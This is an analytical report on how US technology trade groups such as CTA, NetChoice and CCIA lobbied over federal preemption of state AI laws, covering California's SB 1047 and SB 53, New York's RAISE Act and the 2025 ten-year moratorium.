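# The Consumer Technology Association and other technology trade groups on AI regulation and federal preemption

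## CTA, the other trade groups and the dispute over state AI laws

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) is a US trade association that represents companies that make and sell consumer technology. It wants Congress to replace state laws on artificial intelligence with one national standard, and several other technology and business groups want something similar.

Virtually every state considered a bill to regulate AI in 2025, according to *State Legislation*, a page where another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), tracks such bills. Some states passed laws while Congress and federal agencies were still weighing what to do. CTA and its allies call the result a "patchwork" of differing state AI laws that a company must follow at once. The TRE Mag's *A Single Federal Standard Is Essential for America's AI Leadership* gives CTA's count of more than 1,200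 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and more than 100 enacted, or roughly one in twelve. CTA's letters to Congress tend to lead with the number of bills introduced, although companies have to comply only with those that became law.

### CTA and its members

CTA has more than 1,200 member companies and owns CES, the trade show held in Las Vegas every January. The week after CES 2026, the Consumer Technology Association (2026) told a House subcommittee that the show had drawn more than 148,000 attendees and 4,100 exhibitors. Gary Shapiro led the association from 1991 and has testified before Congress more than 20 times. Kinsey Fabrizio, who joined in 2008, took over as president and chief executive on May 1, 2026. Shapiro remains executive chair and spokesman, according to the succession notice from the Consumer Technology Association (2026).

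CTA says in almost everything it sends to Washington that four in five of its members are small, though the wording varies. In a May 2025 letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) put small businesses at 80% of its membership. Four months later, the *Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio* (2025) used the same 80% for "startups or small and mid-sized businesses", which is a wider class. Neither document gives a cutoff for "small". The figure counts a five-person startup and Google as one member each, so it doesn't show who pays most of the dues or has most say over policy.

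CTA's main argument depends on this claim. The argument, made in the letter to Johnson, is that only the largest companies can afford the lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules, so a patchwork of state laws hurts startups and protects Big Tech. This is a reasonable objection to a state law that reaches small firms, but a much weaker one to a bill like California's SB 1047, which covered only models that were very expensive to train.

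### The other trade groups

**NetChoice** represents online businesses and openly favors limited government and light regulation. It is best known for suing states, and its *About Us* page lists cases against Maine, Maryland, Florida and Texas, among others. It also writes to legislators often. By its own count for 2023, it filed testimony 73 times and had six ongoing lawsuits.

**CCIA** describes itself as nonpartisan and says its members are a broad cross section of communications and technology firms. It says it promotes open markets, systems and networks. It joined NetChoice in suing over Florida's and Texas's content moderation laws, and it runs a center on state policy.

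**BSA | The Software Alliance (BSA)** represents companies that sell software mainly to other businesses. It favors briefings, testimony and joint letters. BSA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a panel where staff from Microsoft, Adobe, Box and Workday explained AI risk management to more than 60 Senate aides.

**TechNet** is a network of technology chief executives and other senior executives. It calls itself bipartisan and lobbies in Washington and all 50 states (TechNet, 2023).

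**Chamber of Progress** calls itself center-left, which is unusual among these trade groups. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google lobbyist, founded it. The group works mostly through letters and testimony. It has no connection with the US Chamber of Commerce.

**The U.S. Chamber of Commerce** represents business in general, so many of its members buy AI rather than build it. Its AI working group included over 160 companies and associations from every sector (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). In 2022 it set up a bipartisan commission on AI led by former congressmen John Delaney and Mike Ferguson.

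The groups share some of their largest members. In comments to the White House in March 2025, the Consumer Technology Association cited Google and Microsoft as examples of what its members do with AI. Microsoft is also a BSA member. TechNet's Executive Council includes senior executives of Google and Amazon and the chief executive of Box, another BSA member. Tech Oversight (2024), a group that campaigns against the largest technology companies, also found Apple and Meta on TechNet's member list when it checked in January 2022. NetChoice and CCIA sued Florida and Texas on behalf of members including Facebook and YouTube, and Amazon and Google have backed Chamber of Progress. Endorsements from six groups may therefore represent fewer separate companies than the number of groups suggests.

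### Preemption, moratorium, floor and ceiling

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. It takes several forms, which are easier to tell apart with an example, such as a hypothetical state law that gives AI developers three days to report a serious safety incident to state officials.

Congress could pass a *moratorium*, a ban on states enforcing their AI laws for a fixed period, say ten years. The three-day rule would remain law, but the state could not penalize a developer for reporting late or not at all until the ten years were over. Congress might or might not write a federal reporting rule in the meantime.

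Congress could instead set a *federal floor*, a minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force. If the federal deadline were fifteen days, developers would still have to meet the three-day rule in the state that set it. In a state that allowed thirty days, they would have to report within fifteen.

Under a *federal ceiling*, no state may require more than the federal standard does, so the deadline would be fifteen days everywhere and the three-day rule would be void. Congress can also preempt state law permanently without replacing it, in which case states could require nothing.

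How much state law a federal ceiling removes depends on its scope. Drafters usually exempt general laws, such as a fraud statute that also covers AI scams. The White House's March 2026 proposal would let states keep their laws of general applicability but bar them from regulating AI development, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Lawyers could dispute whether a reporting deadline regulates "development".

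CTA wants a federal AI standard that states cannot exceed. It takes the same position on privacy. The *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum, rejects any privacy law that would let states add their own requirements, arguing that these would confuse consumers and developers.

### CTA's national framework

CTA announced the National AI Policy and Regulatory Framework, its proposal for a federal law, in *CTA Outlines Approach Governing AI Policy, Research and Standards* (2023), and has pointed lawmakers to it ever since. The proposal borrows heavily from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST's guide divides a company's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

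CTA wants Congress to make some of this mandatory. Under its summary, *Shaping the Responsible Future of AI for a Better World*, companies that develop or deploy AI systems would have to adopt a governance framework with procedures for those four functions. Developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems would have additional obligations. A third category, "implementers", covers users who build a system's output into their own work. They would also have to reduce risks in high-risk uses, as CTA explained to NIST in its *Comments on National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Request for Information* (2024).

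The Consumer Technology Association (2024) told the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024 that the obligations would grow with the danger to health and safety, civil rights, privacy or cybersecurity. Lower-risk uses would stay under voluntary good practice. Companies that certify their compliance with an accepted standard would get a safe harbor (some protection from legal liability). Shapiro's 2023 statement allows companies to certify themselves, which is generous because a firm could gain legal protection from a document that no outsider had checked.

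CTA wants new rules to build on existing statutes and the agencies that enforce them, because discrimination and deception are already illegal whether a person or a machine is responsible. In the March 2025 comments, it also asked the White House to exempt businesses already under sector rules, such as those in health care and finance, from any new obligations.

CTA also asks lawmakers to regulate what people do with AI rather than the underlying models. This puts it at odds with most bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because those bills attach duties to a model before it is put to any particular use. In its March 2025 comments, however, CTA accepted "narrowly tailored requirements" for frontier models that reach certain capabilities related to national security. A year earlier, it had told NIST that guidance on testing models for knowledge of biological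 or nuclear weapons would be useful, but warned against audits that might needlessly limit deployment.

Overall, though, CTA's support for federal duties weakened. The 2023 proposal called for Congress to impose some duties on every developer and deployer. By March 2025 CTA wanted self-regulation first, and new rules only where "absolutely necessary" and after a cost-benefit analysis. In October 2025 the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked the White House for an urgent revision of NIST's guide because state bills kept citing it as a baseline. In the same filing it asked the government to treat companies that follow NIST's guides as compliant for AI governance purposes. CTA evidently wants the guide to protect companies that follow it without becoming the basis for state mandates.

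Its wording on preemption has also varied. In the framework summary, it calls for Congress to preempt "all state and local regulations regarding AI". In the March 2025 comments, it asks for preemption of "conflicting or inconsistent" state laws, and in the October filing it describes state laws that place conflicting and overburdensome obligations on AI development. The first wording would cover a strict state law that conflicted with no other law, but the second might not.

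A bigger change came in 2025, when CTA endorsed the ten-year moratorium. Under the 2023 framework, companies would take on federal duties in the same act that relieved them of state ones. A moratorium would lift the state duties first, and federal duties would follow only if Congress wrote them. CTA told Johnson that the moratorium was only a pause while Congress worked, and offered its framework as one model, but a moratorium alone would not oblige Congress to adopt any model.

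### The senators' letter of April 2023

On April 19, 2023, two senators gave an early chance to compare the groups by sending the same five questions to the heads of BSA, CTA, TechNet, the US Chamber, the Business Roundtable and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) (U.S. Senate, 2023). The senators, Democrat John Hickenlooper and Republican Marsha Blackburn, led a subcommittee on consumer protection. Most of the questions were about how member companies would use NIST's new guide, and none were about state law. In June 2020, BSA, CTA, ITI, the US Chamber's technology center and one other group had asked Congress to have NIST start work on that guide (BSA, 2020).

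This time the groups answered separately, and TechNet replied on May 25. It praised the guide, said a federal privacy law should come before any AI law, and wanted Congress to preempt state *privacy* laws. For AI, it asked the federal government to avoid blanket prohibitions and overly prescriptive requirements.

The Consumer Technology Association (2023) replied on June 20 with the results of a member survey. The "vast majority" of respondents already had some risk management framework, and more than half planned to use parts of NIST's, but only a few thought NIST's framework was easy to apply. CTA also warned of a "fractured landscape" of state and federal laws and gave four examples from California, only one of which was a law in force. Two were draft regulations and the other was an inquiry by the attorney general.

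In its reply, dated June 27, the US Chamber called on the federal government to lead on guardrails and did not mention state laws. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, had briefed the senators' staff before it sent its *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science & Transportation Leaders on Responsible AI* (2023) on July 17. ITI also replied in writing, according to a later statement by its president, Jason Oxman. No written reply from BSA is known, but the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-600* shows that its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, testified to the same subcommittee that September.

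In mid-2023, trade groups were not yet routinely asking for preemption of state AI laws. CTA published its framework, which includes express preemption, three months after its reply. TechNet now also asks for federal preemption, together with a risk-based approach, on its *Artificial Intelligence* policy page.

### Two kinds of critics

Opponents of the trade groups fall into two camps. AI safety advocates, such as Encode, Secure AI Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), want rules against severe harm from advanced AI, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Consumer and civil rights groups, such as Public Citizen and Demand Progress, oppose preemption mainly to protect consumers, workers and children from things like biased hiring software and chatbots that harm teenagers.

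A compromise federal law that placed tough duties on frontier developers might win over some safety advocates but offer consumer groups very little. If it also broadly barred states from setting stricter rules, it could override the state laws on hiring or children that the consumer groups care about most.

Both camps can agree that Congress should not override state laws before it has put its own protections in place. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, raised this objection to the White House's March 2026 proposal, Common Dreams reported, and argued that states must keep their powers until federal action ensures safe AI. Because this objection is about timing, a strong enough federal law would answer it, though it would not answer every objection to preemption.

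### What a signature shows

Much of the evidence about what each group wanted consists of letters. A signature on a coalition letter, which several organizations send jointly, shows that a group put its name to that text on that date, but not who wrote it, how much the group cares, or whether the signers agree about anything else. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* reprints a release that quotes BSA's Espinel in support of the funding alongside ARI and the Center for AI Safety. All of them wanted NIST to have the money, but this does not show that BSA shares ARI's views on frontier models.

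Counting names can also mislead, because the same company may be counted twice. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has separate entries for CTA, ITI, Google and Meta, although CTA already represents Google.

A missing signature is even weaker evidence. A group may not sign a letter because nobody asked it to, because its members could not agree in time, or because it objects to one sentence. It may also have made the same request in its own letter, as the associations did in 2023 when they replied separately to Hickenlooper and Blackburn. The same caution applies to later appeals, including the January 2026 coalition letter. Showing that a trade group disagreed with the others requires a statement in which it asks for something different.

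## State bills on frontier models in California and New York, 2024–2025

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of frontier models to guard against mass-casualty attacks and similar disasters. Most of the trade groups opposed it, but for different reasons, which they gave in at least four separate letters.

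### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps) at a cost above $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

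From January 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

The bill's main requirement was that developers take "reasonable care". A court judging this could consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A violation that hurt someone, damaged property or put public safety in imminent danger could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its users.

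### Four letters against SB 1047

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and nine other groups, including CCIA, TechNet and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), wrote first, on May 8, 2024. Their letter, which SIIA (2024) posted, was about an earlier draft, and legislators later dropped some of the provisions the groups criticized, such as certification under penalty of perjury. The groups' broader objection, which also applied to the final bill, was that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, so the bill would burden large, responsible models and miss "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

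NetChoice (2024), Chamber of Progress and six other organizations took nearly the opposite view of the danger in their August letter. They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had misused a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) to cause mass casualties. They also cited a study that concluded language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. That study is about whether a model could become a threat by itself, so it has little bearing on whether a person could use one to build a weapon, the first harm on the bill's list. The lack of a past attack is also weak reassurance, because each generation of models can do things the last one could not.

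The same letter raised a more practical problem with the bill's cost threshold, which relied on the "average market prices" of cloud computing even though large buyers negotiate their own prices and discounts. This is a fair point, although the bill let developers make their own reasonable estimate.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its own letter on August 22. In *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), it accepted that government has a role in regulating AI but called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal work. The Chamber was most concerned about small businesses that build on open-source models.

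CTA signed a letter with only SIIA on August 30, the day after the Senate's final vote. In SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), the two groups called AI safety "a critical issue for policymakers at all levels of government", which is difficult to reconcile with NetChoice's view that the harms were theoretical. CTA and SIIA objected that the bill assumed developers could measure the risk of misuse, but no standards for doing so existed. They wanted the AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, to develop those standards with the companies.

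In its letter, CTA proposed cooperation between the leading companies and the Institute as an alternative to SB 1047, but did not ask for preemption or any binding federal duty. The bill required developers to consider the Institute's guidance, so California did not have to choose between the bill and that cooperation. CTA and SIIA also claimed that developers would have to anticipate "every way that their models could be misused". The bill required reasonable care against a short list of very severe harms, which is a much smaller task.

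Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as the trade groups had wanted. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in *SB 53* (2025), he agreed with CalChamber that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as large ones, and objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he said he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve or no role for California, rejecting both NetChoice's claim about the risk and the argument that only the federal government should deal with it. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act.

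### New York's RAISE Act

In 2025, New York's legislature took up a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. BSA, CCIA, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, SIIA and the think tank R Street Institute opposed it in a joint letter dated May 12, which R Street published as *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). CTA, TechNet and the US Chamber did not sign the letter.

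The signers objected to annual independent audits and to testing requirements that they thought only large companies could afford. They also compared holding developers liable for misuse to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident. The comparison is limited because carmakers are liable for defective brakes, and the debate over frontier models is largely about which safeguards developers should build in before release.

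CCIA (2025) made a narrower and better argument in its own letter on June 3. Once a developer publishes the weights of an open-source model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable equipment can run or alter it, and the developer has little control over what they do. Open-source licenses therefore usually release the developer from liability, and the RAISE Act would have voided those releases. SB 1047 had a similar clause. A legislature could decide that some models are too dangerous to publish this way, but it would be better to decide that openly than through a rule about contracts.

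The bill passed in June. On June 17, NetChoice's policy director, Hedger (2025), also argued in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that requiring companies to describe how they would reduce the risk of harm unconstitutionally compels speech. Hedger cited a federal appeals court's 2024 ruling in NetChoice's case against a California law on websites. If courts accepted this argument, it could threaten laws that require only disclosure.

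In an August 12 letter to California Governor Newsom, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) said the New York bill would threaten open-source models and require "problematic 3rd party audits". It cited New York as an example of the patchwork of state laws that it said California would make worse. Although CTA did not sign the May letter, it evidently shared several of that letter's objections.

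It is unclear whether the New York bill still required audits by then. In July 2025, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called audits arguably the most significant difference between the New York bill and California's SB 53, but it cited an earlier version of the New York bill than the one the legislature passed. The committee's September comparison, written after the audit requirement was removed from SB 53, does not mention audits in the New York bill.

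### SB 53 and its opponents

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to report on frontier models. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of it. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but the state would not tell them which safety measures to use. In July, Wiener agreed to add annual third-party audits starting in 2030.

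In an August 12 letter on five California AI bills, CTA asked Newsom to veto SB 53 if it reached him in its current form. CTA also warned that enacting any of the five would probably lower California's rank on its scorecard of state innovation. BSA and Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended, which gave Wiener a list of changes to consider. CTA listed specific faults too, but its first objection was that regulation this broad should be federal, which no amendment to a state bill could resolve.

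SB 53's compute threshold was based on the number of operations, not their cost, and the July amendments added a test of the developer's annual revenue. Chamber of Progress nevertheless criticized the bill's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", and CTA objected to measuring computing power by cost. SB 1047 had used a cost threshold, so both groups may have repeated an old objection without checking the new text.

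CalChamber and its allies had a different complaint about SB 53's scope. They said the bill should also cover risky models from small developers, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Following their advice could have regulated more small companies, which is in tension with CTA's usual argument that AI rules hurt startups.

### CTA's objections and the enacted law

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), after amendments of September 5 had weakened it considerably. The table compares CTA's objections with the July version of the bill and the enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

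| CTA's objection | Bill after the July amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Timing and scope of transparency reports | Results of risk assessments, due by release | Summaries, still due by release |
| Measuring computing power by cost | No cost test: 10^26 operations and $100 million revenue | No cost test: 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million revenue |
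| Vague definition of "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from an incident, scheme or course of conduct | Same numbers, but from a single incident, with more exclusions |
| AI models are a federal matter | State law | State law, but a state office may accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules |

CTA got what it wanted on audits. Large developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors and disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing each new model, but they can apparently comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved.

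CTA got part of what it wanted on transparency reports. Developers must still publish them by the day a model is released, but they can put the information in the model card (a technical summary that companies often publish anyway) and redact trade secrets. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have to give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

The law defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the July text, which counted any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The law counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. It also excludes information already available in similar form from other sources. The definition is still somewhat vague because developers have to judge what is "foreseeable and material".

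The amendments also met several of CalChamber's requests. They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and removed the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. CalChamber did not get the 60 days it wanted for companies to fix violations. It had also wanted the law to focus on the model's risk instead of revenue, but the revenue threshold stayed and rose.

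CTA was still listed as an opponent on September 11, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The listing therefore doesn't prove that the changes had no effect on CTA's position.

### What New York enacted

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), by the state-policy firm MultiState, cites reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. The changes followed pressure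 from the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies California's thresholds and much of its language on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes some important differences:

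- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, against 15 days in California. In both states they have 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger.
- Large developers must file a statement with a new state office every two years. If privately held, they must name everyone who owns 5% or more.
- The new office can write further reporting rules.
- Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill had allowed $10 million and $30 million.

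Wiley mentions no audit requirement in the final RAISE Act, and SB 53 has none either. The violations Wiley lists are failures by the developer, such as not reporting an incident or not following its own framework. A developer would not owe a fine just because someone else misused its model, so lawmakers largely addressed the objection that NetChoice and CCIA had pressed hardest.

The two laws' deadlines are compatible, because a developer that reports to both states within 72 hours will meet both. Wiley still calls the result "another unique state standard", and CTA would presumably call it a patchwork, but the extra work is mostly a second set of filings, at least until New York's office writes its own rules.

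### The case for SB 53

Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Secure AI Project and its allies argued that the largest developers themselves warn of serious risks but did not have to tell the public how they managed them or report serious incidents. The bill would require companies to publish and follow the kind of plans they had already promised voluntarily. It would not affect smaller companies, because only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars would reach the computing threshold.

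Anthropic, which develops frontier models, also supported SB 53. It agreed with the trade groups that federal rules would be better than a patchwork, but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its main argument was that, without a legal requirement, a company might cut back its safety work to keep up with a less careful rival. Anthropic said it already did most of what the bill required, so it would have to change little, while its competitors would be bound too. That is a reason to discount its endorsement somewhat, although such a rule is meant to constrain companies that would otherwise cut corners.

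### Can developers foresee misuse?

Hedger wrote that developers "cannot possibly foresee every potential misuse", which is surely true, but the bills covered a narrower set of risks. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, and SB 53 deals with foreseeable and material risks of catastrophe.

Developers were already testing for these risks in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted two examples from the report Newsom had commissioned. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and thought that a revision within months might be able to cut the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more.

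This is good evidence against the broad claim that misuse is unforeseeable, but weaker evidence that a developer can predict how likely an attack is or what people will do with a model after modifying it, so CCIA's point about open-source models is still valid.

The committee's other examples are more mixed. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and got instructions for making them. The students did not make any, so the exercise shows that the chatbots' safeguards failed but not that an amateur could have made a pathogen. In a 2022 experiment, researchers altered a drug-design system to seek out toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. The system was specialized and well below the computing thresholds in these bills, which supports CalChamber's argument that size is a poor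 guide to danger.

### Are there standards to audit against?

The industry's argument was better supported here. People who commented on a draft of the California report in March 2025 described an immature market for outside evaluation, a lack of evaluation standards and trouble getting access to the models. CTA and SIIA had made much the same point about measurement in 2024.

The committee responded by delaying the audit requirement until 2030, reasoning that a legal requirement would create demand for auditors and give them time to prepare. The proposed audits would also have been fairly modest, checking whether the developer followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to judge. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even if scientists have not agreed on a measure of catastrophic risk, but the lack of standards matters much more for the harder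 question of whether those were the right tests.

CTA had a reasonable case against immediate audits of how dangerous a model is, but a weaker one against compliance audits that were more than four years away. Without compliance audits, the public in both states must rely mainly on what developers report about themselves and, in California, on whistleblowers. Both laws forbid some false statements, but these are difficult to detect without access to the company's records.

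## The campaign to block state AI laws, May 2025 to March 2026

While California and New York were still working on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing any AI laws. On May 13, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium as part of the budget bill, according to Democratic senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Most of the trade groups backed it, again in separate letters. Over the next ten months they lost twice in Congress, got an executive order from President Trump, and then asked Congress for a more modest-sounding measure.

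### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that mainly made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House version also exempted provisions that imposed criminal liability. The definition of "automated decision system" included any statistical process that produces a score and materially influences a human decision, which on its face would cover ordinary credit scoring.

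In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the safety group ARI, Haykel (2025) assessed whether each of a sample of state laws would survive federal preemption. An Illinois law on AI in hiring and a Utah law requiring businesses to disclose some uses of generative AI would probably not have survived. Texas's data privacy law was at risk because it lets people opt out of automated profiling. California's rules for its own agencies' use of AI would probably have survived.

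The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Senate Republicans were using a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants. A state that took any of $500 million in new money and kept enforcing its AI laws would have risked its whole share of an existing $42.5 billion program, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

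Under the final wording, however, a state could turn down the new money and keep its laws. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the existing program, but Montana's share equaled 22% of its state budget and New York's only 0.3%. New York could easily have refused the new money and gone ahead with the RAISE Act. The moratorium might then have applied mostly to poorer, rural states and left in place the state laws the industry liked least.

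### Separate requests to keep it

CCIA (2025) said on the day of the committee vote that it was "encouraged" by a moratorium on "inconsistent" state regulation, though the text would have blocked consistent state laws as well. NetChoice also applauded the committee.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wrote to Congress twice. Three officers of its Entrepreneur Council, rather than its chief executive, signed the May 20, 2025, letter to Speaker Johnson, a choice that suited CTA's message about startups. In the letter, CTA compared the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The tax act is the closer precedent because it barred certain state taxes without replacing them with a federal tax, but it was much narrower than the moratorium.

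Shapiro signed the second letter, sent to the Senate's leaders on June 24. By then critics were saying that the moratorium would leave consumers unprotected. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) replied that states could still regulate deception, discrimination and safety risks as long as they did so in "technology-neutral ways". This is a good answer for discrimination, because Illinois could still have enforced its general ban on discrimination in hiring, though not its rule that employers disclose their use of AI. But it is a poor answer for frontier models, because a law that makes AI developers publish safety plans has to single out AI. The letter did not mention the broadband condition, or that a state could decline the money.

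The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had sent the Senate a coalition letter on June 9. The other national signatories represented meat companies, independent oil producers, wholesalers, food equipment makers and career colleges. More than 100 state and local business groups also signed, but CTA and the other national technology groups did not. The Chamber's coalition said the moratorium would give Congress time to adopt tailored rules "as necessary", which allows that none might be needed. CTA said Congress would use the time to develop a national framework. NetChoice, in a letter to the Senate, likewise called the moratorium a "temporary pause" that would give the federal government time to write a national approach.

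The Business Software Alliance (BSA) was more guarded. Its *BSA Statement on Proposed 'Pause' on State AI Laws* (2025), issued on June 26, said that the pause "seeks to address a worst-case scenario" of conflicting state laws and that BSA supports consistent national standards, but it did not say that the Senate should pass the pause.

Earlier in 2025, TechNet had asked the White House for a moratorium only on state laws about developing frontier models, and only until national standards were in place. When Cruz later agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the moratorium, TechNet applauded the compromise as a pause on "state AI model development legislation". That phrase fits TechNet's original request better than the Senate provision, which also covered the use of AI in decisions such as hiring.

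Chamber of Progress's position on the provision is unclear. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* does not quote the group as a supporter, but it also doesn't quote NetChoice or CCIA, which both supported the provision.

### The opposition and the 99–1 vote

Both kinds of critics fought the moratorium. Demand Progress (2025) organized a coalition letter that called the provision "total immunity" for companies whose algorithms cause harm. This was an exaggeration, because general laws on fraud and discrimination would still have applied. Encode AI (2025), a safety group, led a separate letter from more than 140 organizations, many of them concerned with children. The two groups also ran a joint campaign to track senators' votes (Demand Progress, 2025).

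Encode mostly talked about harms that were already happening. It warned about deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly, but not about the catastrophic risks that motivated SB 53, in a statement reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. This was probably good politics, since Republican states had also passed laws on deepfake pornography and scams. The committee's Democrats collected objections from 260 state lawmakers in *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

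Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He expected AI to change the world fundamentally within perhaps two years. He wrote that without a plan for federal rules, the country would have "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". Anthropic belonged to TechNet, so TechNet's support for the Cruz–Blackburn deal did not reflect the public position of all its members.

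CTA answered that the pause would give Congress time to act, but the pause would not have required Congress to do so. With state laws frozen for a decade, companies would also have had less reason to want a federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who became a leading supporter of the moratorium, had made a similar point in February 2025 when he said, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

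The Cruz–Blackburn deal would have cut the ten years to five and exempted some laws, including ones on children's online safety. The exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a condition that could have led to years of lawsuits over which laws were exempt. The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* names Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who voted to keep it, so Cruz must have voted against his own provision. The margin shows that the moratorium had no chance of surviving by then, but fewer senators disliked the idea than voted to remove it.

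### The defense bill

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The trade groups published new figures to support this attempt. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) of the US Chamber published estimates of lost jobs. Ten days later, CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) projected a large gain for the Treasury.

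Opponents quickly regrouped. More than 290 state lawmakers, 103 of them Republicans, signed a letter against the plan (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, ARI). ARI's president, Brad Carson, told S&P Global (2025) that preemption would be a "massive blow" to state laws protecting children, workers and privacy. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) asked for "partnership, not preemption". Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) shows how far the two camps' arguments had merged. Its coalition warned about rents and civil rights, and also about AI that helps produce biological weapons.

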